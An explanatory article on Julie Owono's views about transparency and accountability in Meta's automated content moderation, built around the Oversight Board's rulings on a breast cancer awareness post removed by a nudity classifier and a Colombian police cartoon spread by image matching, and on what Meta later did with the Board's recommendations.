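# Julie Owono on accountability and transparency for automated content moderation

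## Who Julie Owono is and what she asks of automated moderation

Julie Owono is a French and Cameroonian lawyer who works on freedom of expression online. She directs Internet Sans Frontières (Internet Without Borders) and has been a member of the Oversight Board since May 2020. The Board, which Meta funds through a trust, reviews the company's decisions about individual posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. In interviews since 2021, Owono has described what she thinks a platform owes people when it takes down their posts, including when no human looked at the post first.

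Meta has to apply its Community Standards, the published rules on what people may post, to billions of posts. In automated enforcement, software removes or restricts a post without a person deciding first. The software is often a classifier, a machine-learning model that estimates whether content belongs to a category such as nudity. Both classifiers and human moderators make mistakes. When Meta removes a post that broke no rule, the person who posted it may not know which rule Meta applied, whether a person or a program applied it, or where to complain.

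Owono grew up in Cameroon, studied international law at the Sorbonne and practised at the Paris Bar. According to the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, where she is an affiliate, she also founded the Content Policy & Society Lab, which began at Stanford, and sat on the expert group that drafted UNESCO's standard on the ethics of AI. ThinkND's *Julie Owono*, a profile from the University of Notre Dame, describes a project of hers to bring local knowledge into algorithmic moderation. She joined the Oversight Board partly for personal reasons. In January 2026, on a podcast the Board sponsored, Ctrl-Alt-Speech's *Five Years of the Oversight Board, from Experiment to Essential Institution*, she said social media had given her a voice and opportunities when she was a young Black immigrant studying in France. When people began talking about an appeals body for those who wanted to defend their right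 to speak there, she decided she had to be part of it.

### Cameroon: publish the rules, then explain them

Owono's advice to platforms predates the Board. In June 2022, in the Technology Policy Institute's *Julie Owono on the Importance of Establishing a Democratic Agenda* (2022), she described how Cameroon's government had cut off the internet entirely and later blocked only social media, saying that it was fighting false news and hate speech. Her organisation concluded that officials did not understand why Facebook and Twitter left up posts that looked wrong to them. In 2018 it advised the companies to publish their rules and explain them to the government, civil society and users, with newspaper advertisements if necessary, and to explain how to report a post. She said that hardly anyone in many countries used the report button, partly because people who get nowhere by reporting to the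 police see little point in reporting to Facebook.

Internet Sans Frontières also brought in foreign diplomats and the telecom operators, since governments order the operators to do the blocking. By Owono's account, the government was reassured, gave up on further blocking, and had caused no incident since. This is a participant's explanation, and other pressures may also have influenced the government. Owono held to the advice in a remark to the magazine Rest of World, reposted by the Berkman Klein Center (2021), saying that investing in moderation meant "not only adding moderators but also explaining to authorities that there are rules".

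### How a case reaches the Board, and what binds Meta

The Oversight Board's bylaws (2025) require users to exhaust Meta's own appeals before appealing to the Board. If the post is eligible, Meta issues a reference number, and the user has 15 days from the company's final decision to submit the case on the Board's website. People who reported a post can also appeal, and Meta can refer cases itself. A committee of Board members selects cases by majority vote. Staff then assign each standard case to a panel of five, including at least one member from the region that the content mainly affects. The panel can question Meta and consult outside experts. It deliberates in private and writes a draft decision, including any dissents. The whole Board reviews the draft and can vote by majority to send the case to a new panel. The Board aims to decide each case within 90 days of announcing it.

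Meta must carry out the ruling on the post within seven days, unless doing so would break the law. It must also look for identical content in a parallel context and act on it, but only if it determines that it has the technical and operational capacity. Policy recommendations are not binding, but Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

Owono made the same distinction in March 2023, in Wonks and War Rooms' *Meta Oversight Board with Julie Owono* (2023), and she placed a high value on the duty to answer. As a campaigner she had made many recommendations to companies, often without result. Now a platform had to explain publicly what it would change and what it considered infeasible. The Board set up an implementation committee to track each recommendation, Meta's response and what the company then does. She reported at the time that Meta had responded to 128 of 180 recommendations,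 but this figure does not show how many it adopted. A later and more useful figure comes from Yoshino and Lemos (2026), who report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that Meta had adopted, in whole or in part, roughly 75 percent of more than 300 recommendations. Both are Board members, and the count is the Board's own. It combines full and partial adoption and does not show how many of the recommendations on automation were adopted.

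The Oversight Board mostly cannot review account bans. It took its first such case only because Meta referred it, and it acknowledged in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) that it has no authority to hear appeals from banned users. The Board received more than 750 eligible public comments, many from people who believed that software had disabled their accounts and that no human had checked, even on appeal.

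On independence, Owono conceded in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026) that Meta chose many of the first members, including her, and remains the trust's only contributor.

Owono's views have to come from what she has said or written under her own name, because outsiders can't tell whether she agreed with a given Oversight Board decision. Facebook (2020) planned for small panels to draft decisions and for the full membership to approve them by majority vote. In expedited cases, and in summary cases, where Meta has already reversed itself, the panel votes alone. The Board's bylaws keep the panelists' names out of the published decision and commit members to joint statements about it. The Board can therefore issue a ruling that Owono opposed, or one from a panel she never sat on, without the public knowing.

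### The three-part test

Owono wants platforms to judge removals by a standard from human-rights law. Her starting point, stated in the Berkman Klein Center's *The complexities of online content moderation* (2022), is that digital rights deserve the same protection as offline ones. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, lets states restrict expression only under conditions that lawyers usually group into three: the restriction must rest on clear rules, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim.

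In the Wonks and War Rooms interview, she turned these conditions into questions about a removed post. Could an ordinary user, and this user in particular, have known exactly what the rules allowed? Was removal proportionate, or would a milder measure have been enough? If the aim was, for example, to protect the lives of a certain group, was there another way to protect them? She told Ctrl-Alt-Speech that the Board soon realised it needed more options than removing a post or leaving it up, and agreed with Meta that it could also order a milder measure, a warning screen.

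Critics doubt that a test for governments transfers so easily to a company. The essay excerpted in The Living Library's *The Meta Oversight Board's First Term* argues that the Board has almost entirely failed to explain how principles meant to constrain state power should apply to private moderation. Owono's answer in 2023 was that states carry the primary duty, but companies can also harm rights, and Meta has publicly committed itself to the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights. This explains why Meta may be held to the standard, but not how to read "necessary" for a firm sorting billions of posts. Her questions also consider one removal at a time, while a classifier applies a policy to millions of posts. If a classifier catches a great deal of harmful material but one in twenty of its removals is wrong, no one can judge whether that is proportionate from the facts of a single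 post.

### What she has asked for, year by year

Her first public comments on automation as a Board member were brief, and came just after the Board ruled on a breast cancer awareness post that an automated system had taken down as nudity. Owono told Heilweil (2021), in *If Mark Zuckerberg won’t fix Facebook’s algorithms problem, who will?*, that the decision proved members understood "the problems that exist with AI, and algorithms, and automated content decisions". But in the same article Evelyn Douek, then a lecturer at Harvard Law School, complained that the public had been promised a supreme court and got "a piddly little traffic court", with no say over the design of the platform.

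Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The Oversight Board upheld the suspension but told Facebook to replace the open-ended penalty with a defined one. In Big Technology's *The Facebook Oversight Board is Making the Most Of Its Limited Power* (2021), Owono said users should expect clear rules, applied "the same way to everyone and not in an arbitrary way".

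A year later Owono told the Technology Policy Institute about the questions the Board had sent the company before ruling, 46 of them as she remembered. One was whether Facebook's algorithms, by favouring content that provokes a reaction, had helped spread the narrative about the election. The company declined to answer, but Owono considered it a victory that the exchange was public, and she hoped other organisations would now press harder on the point.

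That question concerned amplification (which posts the system promotes), not removals. But the Oversight Board faces the same obstacle when it asks about automated enforcement, because its bylaws allow Meta to withhold information it considers unnecessary to the decision, technically infeasible to provide, or subject to legal, privacy or safety concerns. When a refusal is on the record, outsiders can press Meta about it, but they still learn nothing about the algorithm from it.

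Owono's fullest statement on automated moderation comes from the same June 2022 interview, in which she stressed that she was speaking only for herself. She said she found it exhausting to keep reacting to one scandal after another. She wanted users to have clear rules from the start and to know every year how many times the company enforced each of its standards, and by which "type of moderator, automated or human". She also wanted to remove the fear that a moderator who may not speak her language or understand her context, or a machine-learning model, will decide that she can no longer say a certain thing. She objects to arbitrary power over speech, whether a person or a model holds it, so replacing the model with an underinformed person would not resolve her concern.

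She also wanted safeguards in the product before launch. She argued that engineers tend to ask what could go wrong only after something has, and that people building a social network should have to think about safety features much as makers of cybersecurity products have to think about compliance. Her host, Tom Lenard, objected that moderation depends too much on context for anyone to avoid case-by-case judgement. Owono agreed that daily enforcement would always need it, but said moderators also need clear guidance from above and often lack it. The Oversight Board (2024), in its later paper on automation, likewise asked platforms to build in human-rights considerations "early and by design". This advice comes late for Meta, whose systems already run at massive scale, and the Board admitted that such systems are hard to overhaul.

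The yearly counts Owono asked for would be useful. They could show, for example, that software made nine in ten removals under the nudity rule, but not how many of those removals were wrong. Meta could estimate the error rate, the share of all removals that were mistaken, only by having people recheck a representative sample. Owono did not ask for error rates in these interviews. The Board did, for instance in its decision on a Colombian police cartoon that Meta's image matching removed. In its June 2026 account ban decision, the Board also asked for human review to be prioritised in edge cases and for users to be told what part automation played in the review of a disabled account.

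Owono has taken up the demands for notice and appeal, and appeal is why she joined the Board. She told Ctrl-Alt-Speech that Facebook used to take a post down "and that was the end of the story", and she credited a Board recommendation with the change that now lets users learn which policy they broke.

In 2023 Owono drew five lessons from her time on the Board. The first was governance, meaning that platforms need outside bodies with no stake in the company's commercial interests. In her personal view, this applied to the tech industry in general. The second was transparency, because secrecy feeds theories about political bias, and the third was diversity, because most of Meta's users live outside North America and Europe. The fourth was principles, meaning that the same rules should bind everyone. She later recounted that the Board had examined Meta's cross-check programme and exposed a separate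 moderation channel for high-profile users. The fifth was partnership, because neither platforms nor governments nor the Board can solve the problem alone, and outside oversight lasts only if companies act on its proposals.

Owono makes the lesson on diversity more pointed in *Board Member Spotlight*, an Oversight Board Q&A, where she said the costs of bad moderation "are not evenly distributed". She said the people it tends to fail include speakers of lower-resource languages (those with comparatively little text for training a model), users in conflict zones, and journalists and activists who face coordinated harassment. She gave no figures. If she is right, a single error rate for the whole platform would hide the failures that worry her most, since a low rate in English could offset a high one in a language with far fewer posts. Meta would have to break the rate down by language to show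 them.

### 1.5 million appeals, 23 decisions

The Board's small size makes it hard to rely on for any of this. Owono told the Technology Policy Institute in October 2021, citing figures from memory, that it had received about 1.5 million appeals and published 23 decisions, or roughly one for every 65,000 appeals. She noted that some appeals were never serious, such as those from people who write in to say they dislike the CEO. When Lenard asked whether a machine sorted the appeals, she replied that she took no part in the filtering and could not answer accurately. That is an awkward gap for a body that presses Meta on the same subject. Yoshino and Lemos put the total at more than 200 decisions by July 2026, which is still a tiny proportion of appeals.

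Owono replies that the Board exists to set precedents rather than to correct errors one at a time, so it picks cases that raise a recurring problem. Her example was a post that used a quotation attributed to a figure in the Nazi regime to criticise the Trump administration. After ruling on it, the Board asked Meta how it was treating similar quotations elsewhere, such as in criticism of India's response to Covid. She made the same argument in 2026 against the complaint that the Board hears only "60 ish" cases a year, saying that a well-chosen case can change the experience of nearly every user.

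This argument is persuasive when the remedy is a general rule. Once Meta agrees to tell people why it removed their posts, everyone benefits, almost regardless of how many cases led to the change. The argument is weaker when the remedy depends on judgement. A person who quotes a Nazi to attack a politician and a person who quotes him in admiration may post identical words, so the precedent helps only to the extent that Meta's moderators and software can tell them apart. A Board precedent also does not bind Meta as a higher court's ruling binds a lower court, because Meta decides what it is able to apply beyond the post itself. And because the Board deliberately chooses emblematic cases rather than a random sample of removals, even several hundred decisions could not show how often Meta's automated enforcement is wrong.

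## The breast cancer awareness post removed by a nudity classifier

In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink picture for Pink October, the yearly breast cancer awareness campaign. A title in Portuguese indicated that the picture showed signs of the disease. It contained eight photographs with labels such as "ripples", "clusters" and "wounds". Five showed uncovered female nipples, and in the other three they were out of shot or behind a hand. A classifier that Facebook had trained to find nudity in photos detected the post and removed it without anyone looking at it first.

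Facebook's rules allowed the post. According to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, the full ruling in case 2020-004-IG-UA, the Community Standard on adult nudity bans uncovered female nipples but makes an exception for health purposes such as breast cancer awareness. The user appealed to Facebook without success. It is unclear whether a person ever read that appeal, because the pandemic had reduced Facebook's review capacity and the company had said that not every appeal would get human review. The user then appealed to the Board. Facebook noticed its mistake only after the Board selected the case, and restored the post at the start of December. The Board ruled for the user on 28 January 2021, in its first batch of decisions.

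### Why the Board ruled on a post that was already back

Facebook publicly welcomed the review. In its statement *Oversight Board Selects Case on Breast Cancer Symptoms and Nudity* (2020), it promised to treat the decision as binding and invited policy guidance. But in its filings, it asked the Board to decline the case. The Board's charter covers cases where people "disagree with the outcome of Facebook's decision", and Facebook argued that nobody disagreed any more.

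The Oversight Board answered that the disagreement only has to exist when the user runs out of appeals inside the company. Otherwise Facebook could end any case by correcting its decision once the Board had pointed out the mistake, and the Board would become one more stage of Facebook's appeals process. Restoring the post in December also did not undo the harm, because by the Board's account it had been missing for all of October, the awareness month. Facebook (renamed Meta in October 2021) has since lost this argument in practice, because the Board now issues summary decisions in cases where the company has corrected its mistake.

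Facebook also argued that the Board should consider only the outcome, since it made no difference whether a person or a program had removed the post. This argument has some merit, because the user lost the same month either way. The Board replied that when software does the whole job, the policy is in effect part of the code, so anyone reviewing how Facebook applies the policy has to review the automation too. The reply is persuasive because a moderator's mistake may affect one post, but a classifier that gets one awareness post wrong is likely to get similar posts wrong wherever Facebook uses it.

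### How the classifier went wrong

The Board and Meta disagree about what caused the error. The Board said the system had failed to recognise the words "breast cancer", which appeared in Portuguese at the top left of the image. In its February 2021 reply, *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, Meta accepted that the system was wrong but denied that this failure was the cause.

By Meta's account, the classifier learns from a large set of posts that reviewers have confirmed as breaking or not breaking the rules. It predicts whether a new post breaks them, taking into account any text on the image. Posts about breast cancer are very rare on Instagram compared with nudity that does break the rules, so the classifier had few such posts to learn from. Meta also could not allow everything containing the words "breast cancer", because some people add them to get a post past the system.

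Overall accuracy figures can also hide errors on rare kinds of posts. Suppose one nude image in a thousand were an awareness post and all the others broke the rules. A classifier that removed every nude image would be right 99.9 percent of the time but wrong about every awareness post. Meta said that it typically launches automated removal only when it is at least as accurate as human reviewers. That standard offers limited reassurance, because a classifier can meet it while wrongly removing every post in a small permitted group.

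If the Board was right, the system mainly needed to read text better, perhaps especially in Portuguese, though neither side said whether the same picture with an English title would have stayed up. If Meta was right, the classifier needed more examples of permitted nudity and human review of its less certain predictions. Meta promised both in its reply, and its later repairs also included better use of text.

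### Why automation alone was disproportionate

The Oversight Board judged that the removal failed two parts of the three-part test for limits on speech, one of which was clarity. Instagram's own Community Guidelines allowed photos of mastectomy scars and breastfeeding but did not mention breast cancer awareness, and the removal notice quoted only those guidelines. A user who read them would have concluded that the post broke the rules. Meta later acknowledged that the same notice on Facebook would have mentioned the health exception.

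The Board also found a failure of proportionality. It accepted that automated tools are essential for finding posts that may break the rules. But it objected to letting software with a limited ability to interpret context make the decision alone, without an audit of its mistakes or a guaranteed way to reach a human reviewer. It said such a system removes too much content and so interferes with speech more than the aim requires.

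The Board did accept fast automated removal of child abuse images and of intimate images shared without consent, where the harm is immediate and irreparable. Facebook had defended its nudity rule partly as a way to catch such material. But the company has separate rules against both, and the Board wanted it to enforce those rules, and tell users it was doing so, instead of relying on the ban on adult nudity. Even for these removals, the Board asked for audits and human appeals.

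The Board also raised the issue of discrimination in its ruling. Facebook's rules ban uncovered female nipples but not male ones, so a classifier that enforces them inaccurately will mostly take down pictures of women. The Board concluded that this would probably burden women more, and that in this case it put their right to health at risk as well as their freedom of expression. It gave no figures for removals by sex, so its reasoning supports the claim that women are affected more but doesn't show by how much.

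### Six recommendations on automation

The binding part of the ruling changed nothing for the user, whose post had already been restored. Engadget's *Facebook's oversight board's first judgments overturn four moderation decisions* reported that a group of critics calling itself the Real Facebook Oversight Board had dismissed the official board as "oversight theatre". The group said the board could examine only specific cases, not deep flaws in the system. In this case the Board did address the system, but through recommendations that Facebook could refuse.

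Meta and the Oversight Board keep separate records of what happened to the Board's recommendations. Meta updated its record, *Oversight Board recommendations*, in June 2026. The Board's record is an undated tracker that rates the evidence Meta has provided.

| What the Board asked for | Meta's status, June 2026 | Oversight Board's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Better detection of text in images, so that awareness posts are not wrongly flagged | Implementing fully, in progress | Implemented |
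| Notice of the specific rule behind a removal | Implementing in part, complete | Partly implemented |
| Notice that automation was used | Implementing fully, complete | Meta reported doing this but published no proof |
| Appeal to a person against automated nudity removals | Implementing fully, complete | Meta declined |
| Continuous internal audit of a representative sample of automated removals | No separate entry | Meta reported doing this but published no proof |
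| Published counts of automated removals for each rule, and the share reversed after human review | Implementing in part, in progress | Progress reported |

### Better detection, and the same mistake again

Meta acted most clearly on text detection. Meta (2021) described keyword-based improvements early that year, followed by a new model that estimates whether a nude image also relates to health. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, Instagram began using improved detection of breast cancer context from text in July 2021. From 25 February to 27 March 2023, this detection helped send human reviewers an additional 2,500 pieces of content that the system would previously have removed.

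This is evidence that the change affected decisions, but it does not show how many of the 2,500 the reviewers then left up, or how many awareness posts the software still removed. The change prevented many wrongful removals if most of the 2,500 were permitted health posts, but mainly gave reviewers more work if most came from people using the words to disguise prohibited nudity. Meta gave the Board a different figure, 1,000 pieces of content between 21 March and 18 April 2023, and the published accounts do not explain why it is so much lower for a period of similar length. Neither period includes October, when the awareness campaign takes place.

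The Oversight Board has since seen the same mistake again. In *Breast Self-Exam*, a case from Spain, Meta removed an animated video about checking for breast cancer nine years after a user posted it. The user wrote that "if they were male breasts, nothing would have happened". The video had fewer than 500 views, and the Board could not establish why Meta acted on it after so long.

The Oversight Board later took up a larger group of cases in *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025). Fifteen users from eleven countries had posts removed in October and November 2024, again around the awareness month. Six posts had illustrations of symptoms, five showed mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos, and four paired photographs with personal accounts of the disease. Meta restored all fifteen after the Board raised them.

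The Board did not say in either decision whether software or a person had removed the posts, so these cases do not prove that the classifier repeated its error. Fifteen posts also cannot show how common the mistake is, but Meta's own appeals failed fifteen people whose posts, in the Board's view, clearly fell within the exceptions.

Awareness months are predictable, and the Oversight Board later asked Meta to prepare for them. In *Eating Disorder Awareness Posts* (2025), the Board analysed a sample of more than 18,000 Instagram posts and found that their number rose sharply during Eating Disorders Awareness Week. It proposed a calendar of such periods and suggested that Meta could monitor campaign hashtags or speed up appeals during them. It also recommended that Meta disclose what it already does to prevent wrongful removals during these periods. Meta had answered none of the Board's 14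 questions in that case, but in January 2026 it agreed to the recommendation in full. In June it still listed the work as in progress.

### Notice and appeal

Meta (2022) launched notifications that name the Community Standard a post has violated. They were available worldwide in English, with translation under way, and Meta credited seven Board recommendations, including the one from this case to tell users the specific rule. Naming the Community Standard is a little less exact than that, because a standard contains many rules and exceptions. A notice that named only "adult nudity" would not have told the Brazilian user that there was an exception for breast cancer awareness.

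Meta was more hesitant about disclosing automation. In its 2021 reply, it worried that people's existing ideas about machines and reviewers would lead them to misread the disclosure. It also said that many decisions involve both, as when a reviewer removes one image and software then removes identical copies. By November 2021, Meta was testing a notice on Facebook that told people whether technology or a reviewer had made the decision. It planned to check whether people better understood who had removed their post, whether they appealed more, and whether they broke the rules again. More appeals would cost Meta money but would be welcome if many of the removals were wrong.

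Meta and the Oversight Board disagree about whether Meta accepted the recommendation on human appeals. Meta said that a reviewer handles any appeal against a nudity removal except when capacity is short, and it now lists the recommendation as complete. The Board says that Meta declined it. The Board seems to have wanted an assurance, while Meta described its normal practice. The exception is serious because the Brazilian user appealed when the pandemic had made reviewers scarce. In 2025 the Board argued that the fifteen restored posts showed why Meta should implement the recommendation.

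But human review does not guarantee a correct result. In the two cases about eating disorders, software flagged the posts and people decided to remove them. On appeal, according to the Oversight Board, a reviewer found in each case that the post broke no rules. Meta sent both posts for a second review, but the images failed to load in the reviewers' tool, and the company let the original removals stand. An appeals process needs working tools and a sensible way to settle disagreements, in addition to human reviewers.

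### Why reversals cannot replace an audit

Meta merged the proposed audit with the recommendation on text detection. In November 2021 it marked the combined item complete and described its new nudity model, but no audit. The Oversight Board later objected that Meta had never engaged with the audit procedure. The omission was significant because the audit would have measured something that appeals cannot.

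In an invented example, software removes 1,000 posts, 50 users appeal, and human reviewers reverse 40 of those removals. The overturn rate is 40 out of 50, or 80 percent, which sounds terrible, but the known errors are 40 out of 1,000 removals, or 4 percent, which sounds quite good. Neither figure is the error rate, because nobody has checked the 950 removals that weren't appealed. Even if the reviewers got all 50 appeals right, the true error rate could be anything from 4 percent, if all 950 were correct, to 99 percent, if all 950 were wrong.

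People who appeal are not a random sample of users whose posts were removed. They may be the ones most confident that they did nothing wrong, which would make the overturn rate higher than the error rate. Others may not notice the removal, understand the notice, or expect an appeal to help.

Now suppose that Meta picks 200 of the 1,000 removals at random and has careful reviewers recheck them. They find 30 mistakes, or 15 percent, which suggests roughly 150 wrongful removals in all. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between about 10 and 20 percent. Appeals corrected 40 of the wrongful removals, or about a quarter. Calculating that share requires both an audit to estimate the number of wrongful removals and reversal data to count those corrected. This is a good reason to want both, as the Board did.

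The audit could miss the kind of error made in this case. If only one nudity removal in 500 involved breast cancer awareness, a representative sample of 1,000 removals would contain about two such posts, too few to show how often Meta wrongly removes them. Meta would need to sample health posts separately or draw extra samples in October. The audit also depends on the people rechecking the removals, who can make mistakes. And because the Board asked in 2021 for an internal audit, Meta could have carried it out in full without publishing the result.

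Meta has tended to answer questions about accuracy with other figures. When the Oversight Board asked in a later case for regular checks of reviewers' accuracy, the company replied that it already collected data on removals and restorations. The Board responded that figures from user appeals are not a measure of accuracy. Meta has also given the Board a summary of accuracy data in confidence, which does not help outsiders.

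Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content people posted in a quarter. Meta could hardly have arrived at this figure without rechecking some removals, so it may now be doing something close to an audit. But the percentage is a share of everything people posted, most of which Meta never removed. If people posted 200 billion pieces of content, Meta could have wrongly removed almost 200 million of them and still reported the same figure. To calculate an error rate, Meta would have to divide wrongful removals by all removals, and it would have to do this for the nudity rule alone to say anything about breast cancer posts.

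### How the recommendations compare with Owono's demands

Commenting on this ruling to Heilweil in 2021, Owono praised the members' understanding of automation in general terms and did not discuss the individual recommendations. Several of them overlap with her own demands. Her wish for clear rules from the start fits the Board's request that notices cite the specific rule, and she has since welcomed the change that lets users learn which policy they broke. The Board also asked for appeals to be reviewed by a person. Owono is more demanding in one respect, since she also worries about reviewers who do not know the user's language or context. The recommended audit goes beyond anything she requested in her early interviews.

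The Board's request most closely matches hers for yearly counts, although the Board also wanted to know how many automated removals people later reversed. Meta has since published some of these counts under European law. Its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers the European Union from January to June 2025. Meta removed 2,884,181 posts and other items under the adult nudity rule, 2,699,160 of them (about 94 percent) by automation. Under the bullying and harassment rule, about 15 percent of removals were automated.

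Outsiders can use counts like these to decide where to look first. Automation removes so many posts for nudity that even a low error rate would affect many people. If 2 percent of those automated removals were wrong, Facebook would have made about 54,000 mistakes in half a year in the EU alone. The count would not include the Brazilian post, because it was on Instagram and outside Europe.

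## The Colombian police cartoon removed by image matching

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon in a comment on another user's post. The cartoon imitated the National Police crest but showed three officers with raised batons kicking and beating a person who lay bleeding beside a book and a pencil. The caption included the words "Bolillo y Pata", which Meta translated as "Baton and Kick".

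Meta's software removed the cartoon 16 months later, in January 2022. The comment had three views by then, and nobody had reported it. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), the full ruling in case 2022-004-FB-UA, the software had matched the cartoon to an image Meta had stored as breaking its rule on dangerous individuals and organisations. The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal, but under its rule against inciting violence. After the Board selected the case, Meta acknowledged that the cartoon broke neither rule and restored it, about a month after taking it down. The Board formally overturned the removal on 15 September 2022.

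### How an image bank works

A classifier, like the one that removed the breast cancer post, estimates whether a new picture breaks a rule, whereas image matching only finds copies of pictures that people have already judged. Meta keeps those judgements in its Media Matching Service banks.

A reviewer first finds an image that seems suitable for a bank. Meta told the Board that, for the rule on dangerous organisations, two reviewers must then agree before the image is added. Software converts the image into a hash, a string of data that identifies it, and stores the hash in a bank for a particular rule or part of a rule. The cartoon went into a bank for criminal organisations.

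Software then compares other images on the platform with the hashes in the bank. Meta can have it check only new uploads or search older posts as well. It must have searched older posts for matches with the cartoon's bank, since the bank led to the removal of a comment from 2020. Meta also chooses what happens to a match. The software can delete it, put a warning screen over it, or leave it alone if reviewers banked the image as permitted.

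The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a digital rights group that sent the Board a submission on the case, thought Meta probably uses perceptual hashing. This method can still recognise a picture after someone rotates it or adds a watermark, but larger changes, such as text laid over the picture, will probably prevent a match. The hash contains no information about why someone posted the picture. That matters a great deal for a photograph of a massacre, which a supporter of the killers and a war reporter might both post, but hardly at all for images of child sexual abuse, which are generally illegal in any context.

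### 210 successful appeals, and the image stayed in the bank

According to the Board's ruling, the cartoon was added to the image-matching bank because of a human reviewer's mistake. The Board did not explain how this happened when two reviewers were required to agree. Perhaps both mistook the mock crest for a criminal group's emblem, but that is a guess.

Once the cartoon was in the bank, Meta's software removed copies of it from other people's posts. Users appealed 215 of these removals, and reviewers reversed 210, or about 98 percent. The user in this case was apparently one of the five whose appeals failed. Each successful appeal restored one post but left the cartoon in the bank, where it could keep causing removals.

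Meta had safeguards against this. One system raised an alert when a banked image went viral, and another when many people successfully appealed against its removal. Both covered this bank, and an alert about the cartoon reached Meta's engineers around the time Meta removed the user's comment. A month later, when the Board raised the case, nobody had reviewed the image or taken it out of the bank. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the teams responsible. Meta said some delay was normal but did not say when it would have dealt with the alert.

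Meta reversed all the remaining removals, and the penalties it had imposed on people's accounts, only after that. The public still does not know how many posts it had removed. Meta verified the total through a long process, then barred the Board from publishing it, saying the number did not accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems. Meta's objection is reasonable, because one bad image is weak evidence about a bank that may hold thousands of good ones. But the total would have shown how much harm this mistake did. Without it, readers have to rely on the Board's statement that the number was significant and the removals "extremely disproportionate", even for a company of Meta's size.

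The Board found the rules clear enough this time, but it objected that removing a permitted cartoon served no legitimate aim and that the design of the banks had let one error spread so widely. It considered the error especially serious because the cartoon criticised police violence, and human-rights law gives political speech strong protection.

Matching can also go wrong without a reviewer making a mistake. The Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that Meta had reported restoring more than 413,000 pieces of content in early 2022 after a bug in its matching technology. That number gives some idea of how much content a matching error can affect before Meta corrects it.

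### What human review could not fix

The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) uses the cartoon to illustrate how automation amplifies human error. People decided to put the image in the bank, and a reviewer may also have rejected the user's appeal, though Meta did not say who or what handled it. More human involvement would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved. Reviewers decided nearly all of the 215 appeals correctly, but Meta still left the image in the bank. Those decisions should have removed the image from the bank as well as restored the individual posts.

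Appeals are a poor guide to the error rate of automated removals in general, but they are much more informative about a single banked image. Suppose the cartoon had broken the rules, and reviewers wrongly reversed one in ten correct removals. If they decided each appeal independently, the chance that the first five would all succeed would be one in 100,000. Meta could therefore have suspected a mistake well before 210 appeals had succeeded.

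Some images should stay in the bank even after a run of successful appeals. For example, journalists who post a photograph of a massacre might appeal and win, while the killers' supporters who post it accept the removal. In that case Meta should keep detecting the image but have a person review each match. The Center recommended this approach for any material whose meaning depends on context, with automatic removal only for the worst material, which breaks the rules wherever it appears.

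The Center also warned that moderators may be more willing to remove an image if they know it matches a bank of dangerous material. Meta told the Board that banks can give reviewers guidance on banked content, so the risk is realistic, though most of the reviewers who saw the cartoon on appeal were evidently not swayed. The Center wanted moderators to be able to challenge a hash they thought was wrong. It also wanted Meta to tell users when a bank match had led to a removal, and to let them appeal the decision to bank the image. That right of appeal would be valuable because a user who won would protect everyone else who posted the picture. The Board did not recommend it.

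Owono appears not to have commented publicly on this case, and the cases she named in her 2023 Wonks and War Rooms interview concerned the Kurdistan Workers' Party and the Taliban. But the ruling is relevant to her complaint that users cannot see who or what decides about their speech. She wants yearly counts split between human and automated moderators, which would probably list every removal of the cartoon as automated without showing that people made the original mistake. Separate counts for classifiers and image banks would be more useful. Owono also worries about moderators who do not understand a user's context. A bank makes that problem worse, because a reviewer who misreads a picture once can in effect decide for everyone who posts it.

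### Three recommendations

The Board made three recommendations and specified how to tell whether each had been carried out. Meta last updated its list of their status on 7 August 2026.

| What the Board asked for | What would count as implementation | Meta's status, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reassess banked images that attract many appeals, many of them successful | Meta tells the Board which rates trigger a review and confirms publicly that reviews cover all banks of prohibited content | Implementing in part, complete |
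| Limit the time between flagging a banked image for re-review and removing it from the bank | Meta sets a target, tells the Board, and provides data on its progress over a year | Implementing in part, in progress |
| Publish error rates for wrongly banked content under each rule | The figures appear in Meta's regular enforcement report | No further action |

"Complete" in this list means that Meta has finished what it promised to do, which can be less than the Board requested.

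### The appeals circuit breaker

Meta's answer to the first recommendation included a feature it calls an "appeals circuit breaker". Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes how the feature pauses action on a group of matching images after a small number of successful appeals, if the ratio of successful to unsuccessful appeals is reasonable. Reviewers can then re-review the image and remove it from the bank. Meta also said its teams move permitted images to an "ignore" bank, which stops the software from removing them.

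Users won 210 appeals against the cartoon's removal and lost five, so almost any sensible setting of the feature would have paused the removals early on. But Meta did not publish the settings. It said only that it expected more of its banking teams to adopt the feature, and that others were developing ways to flag such images for re-review.

Meta (2023) reported in May that staff in some policy areas were still checking successful appeals by hand to find images wrongly added to the bank. It hoped to automate this work within the year so that images would be removed from the bank sooner after a successful appeal.

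For some rules, Meta now also required at least three reviewers to agree before banking an image. If each reviewer wrongly condemned one image in 20, and their mistakes were independent, two reviewers would both wrongly condemn one in 400, and three would all wrongly condemn one in 8,000. The benefit would be much smaller for an image like the cartoon, because a mock crest that misleads one reviewer who doesn't know Colombian politics could easily mislead two more.

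By November, Meta (2023) had declared the first recommendation complete. It cited a working group that advises the banking teams and was still revising the rules for reassessing images with many successful appeals "where applicable". This does not meet the Board's second condition, which was public confirmation that reassessment was active for every bank of prohibited content.

### From a month to 36 hours

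Meta at first resisted a single time limit because its banks enforce different rules and serve different purposes. It said some established banks already flagged images with high appeal rates within 48 hours for possible review. A year later it agreed to seek an upper limit where feasible, but moved the work to its long-term list.

Meta described the most concrete improvement in its report on the second half of 2024. It had built a system to detect when a banked image matches a large volume of permitted posts. The system suspends action on the image until someone reviews it, which Meta expects its teams to do within 36 hours. If the image turns out to be permitted, Meta removes it from the bank.

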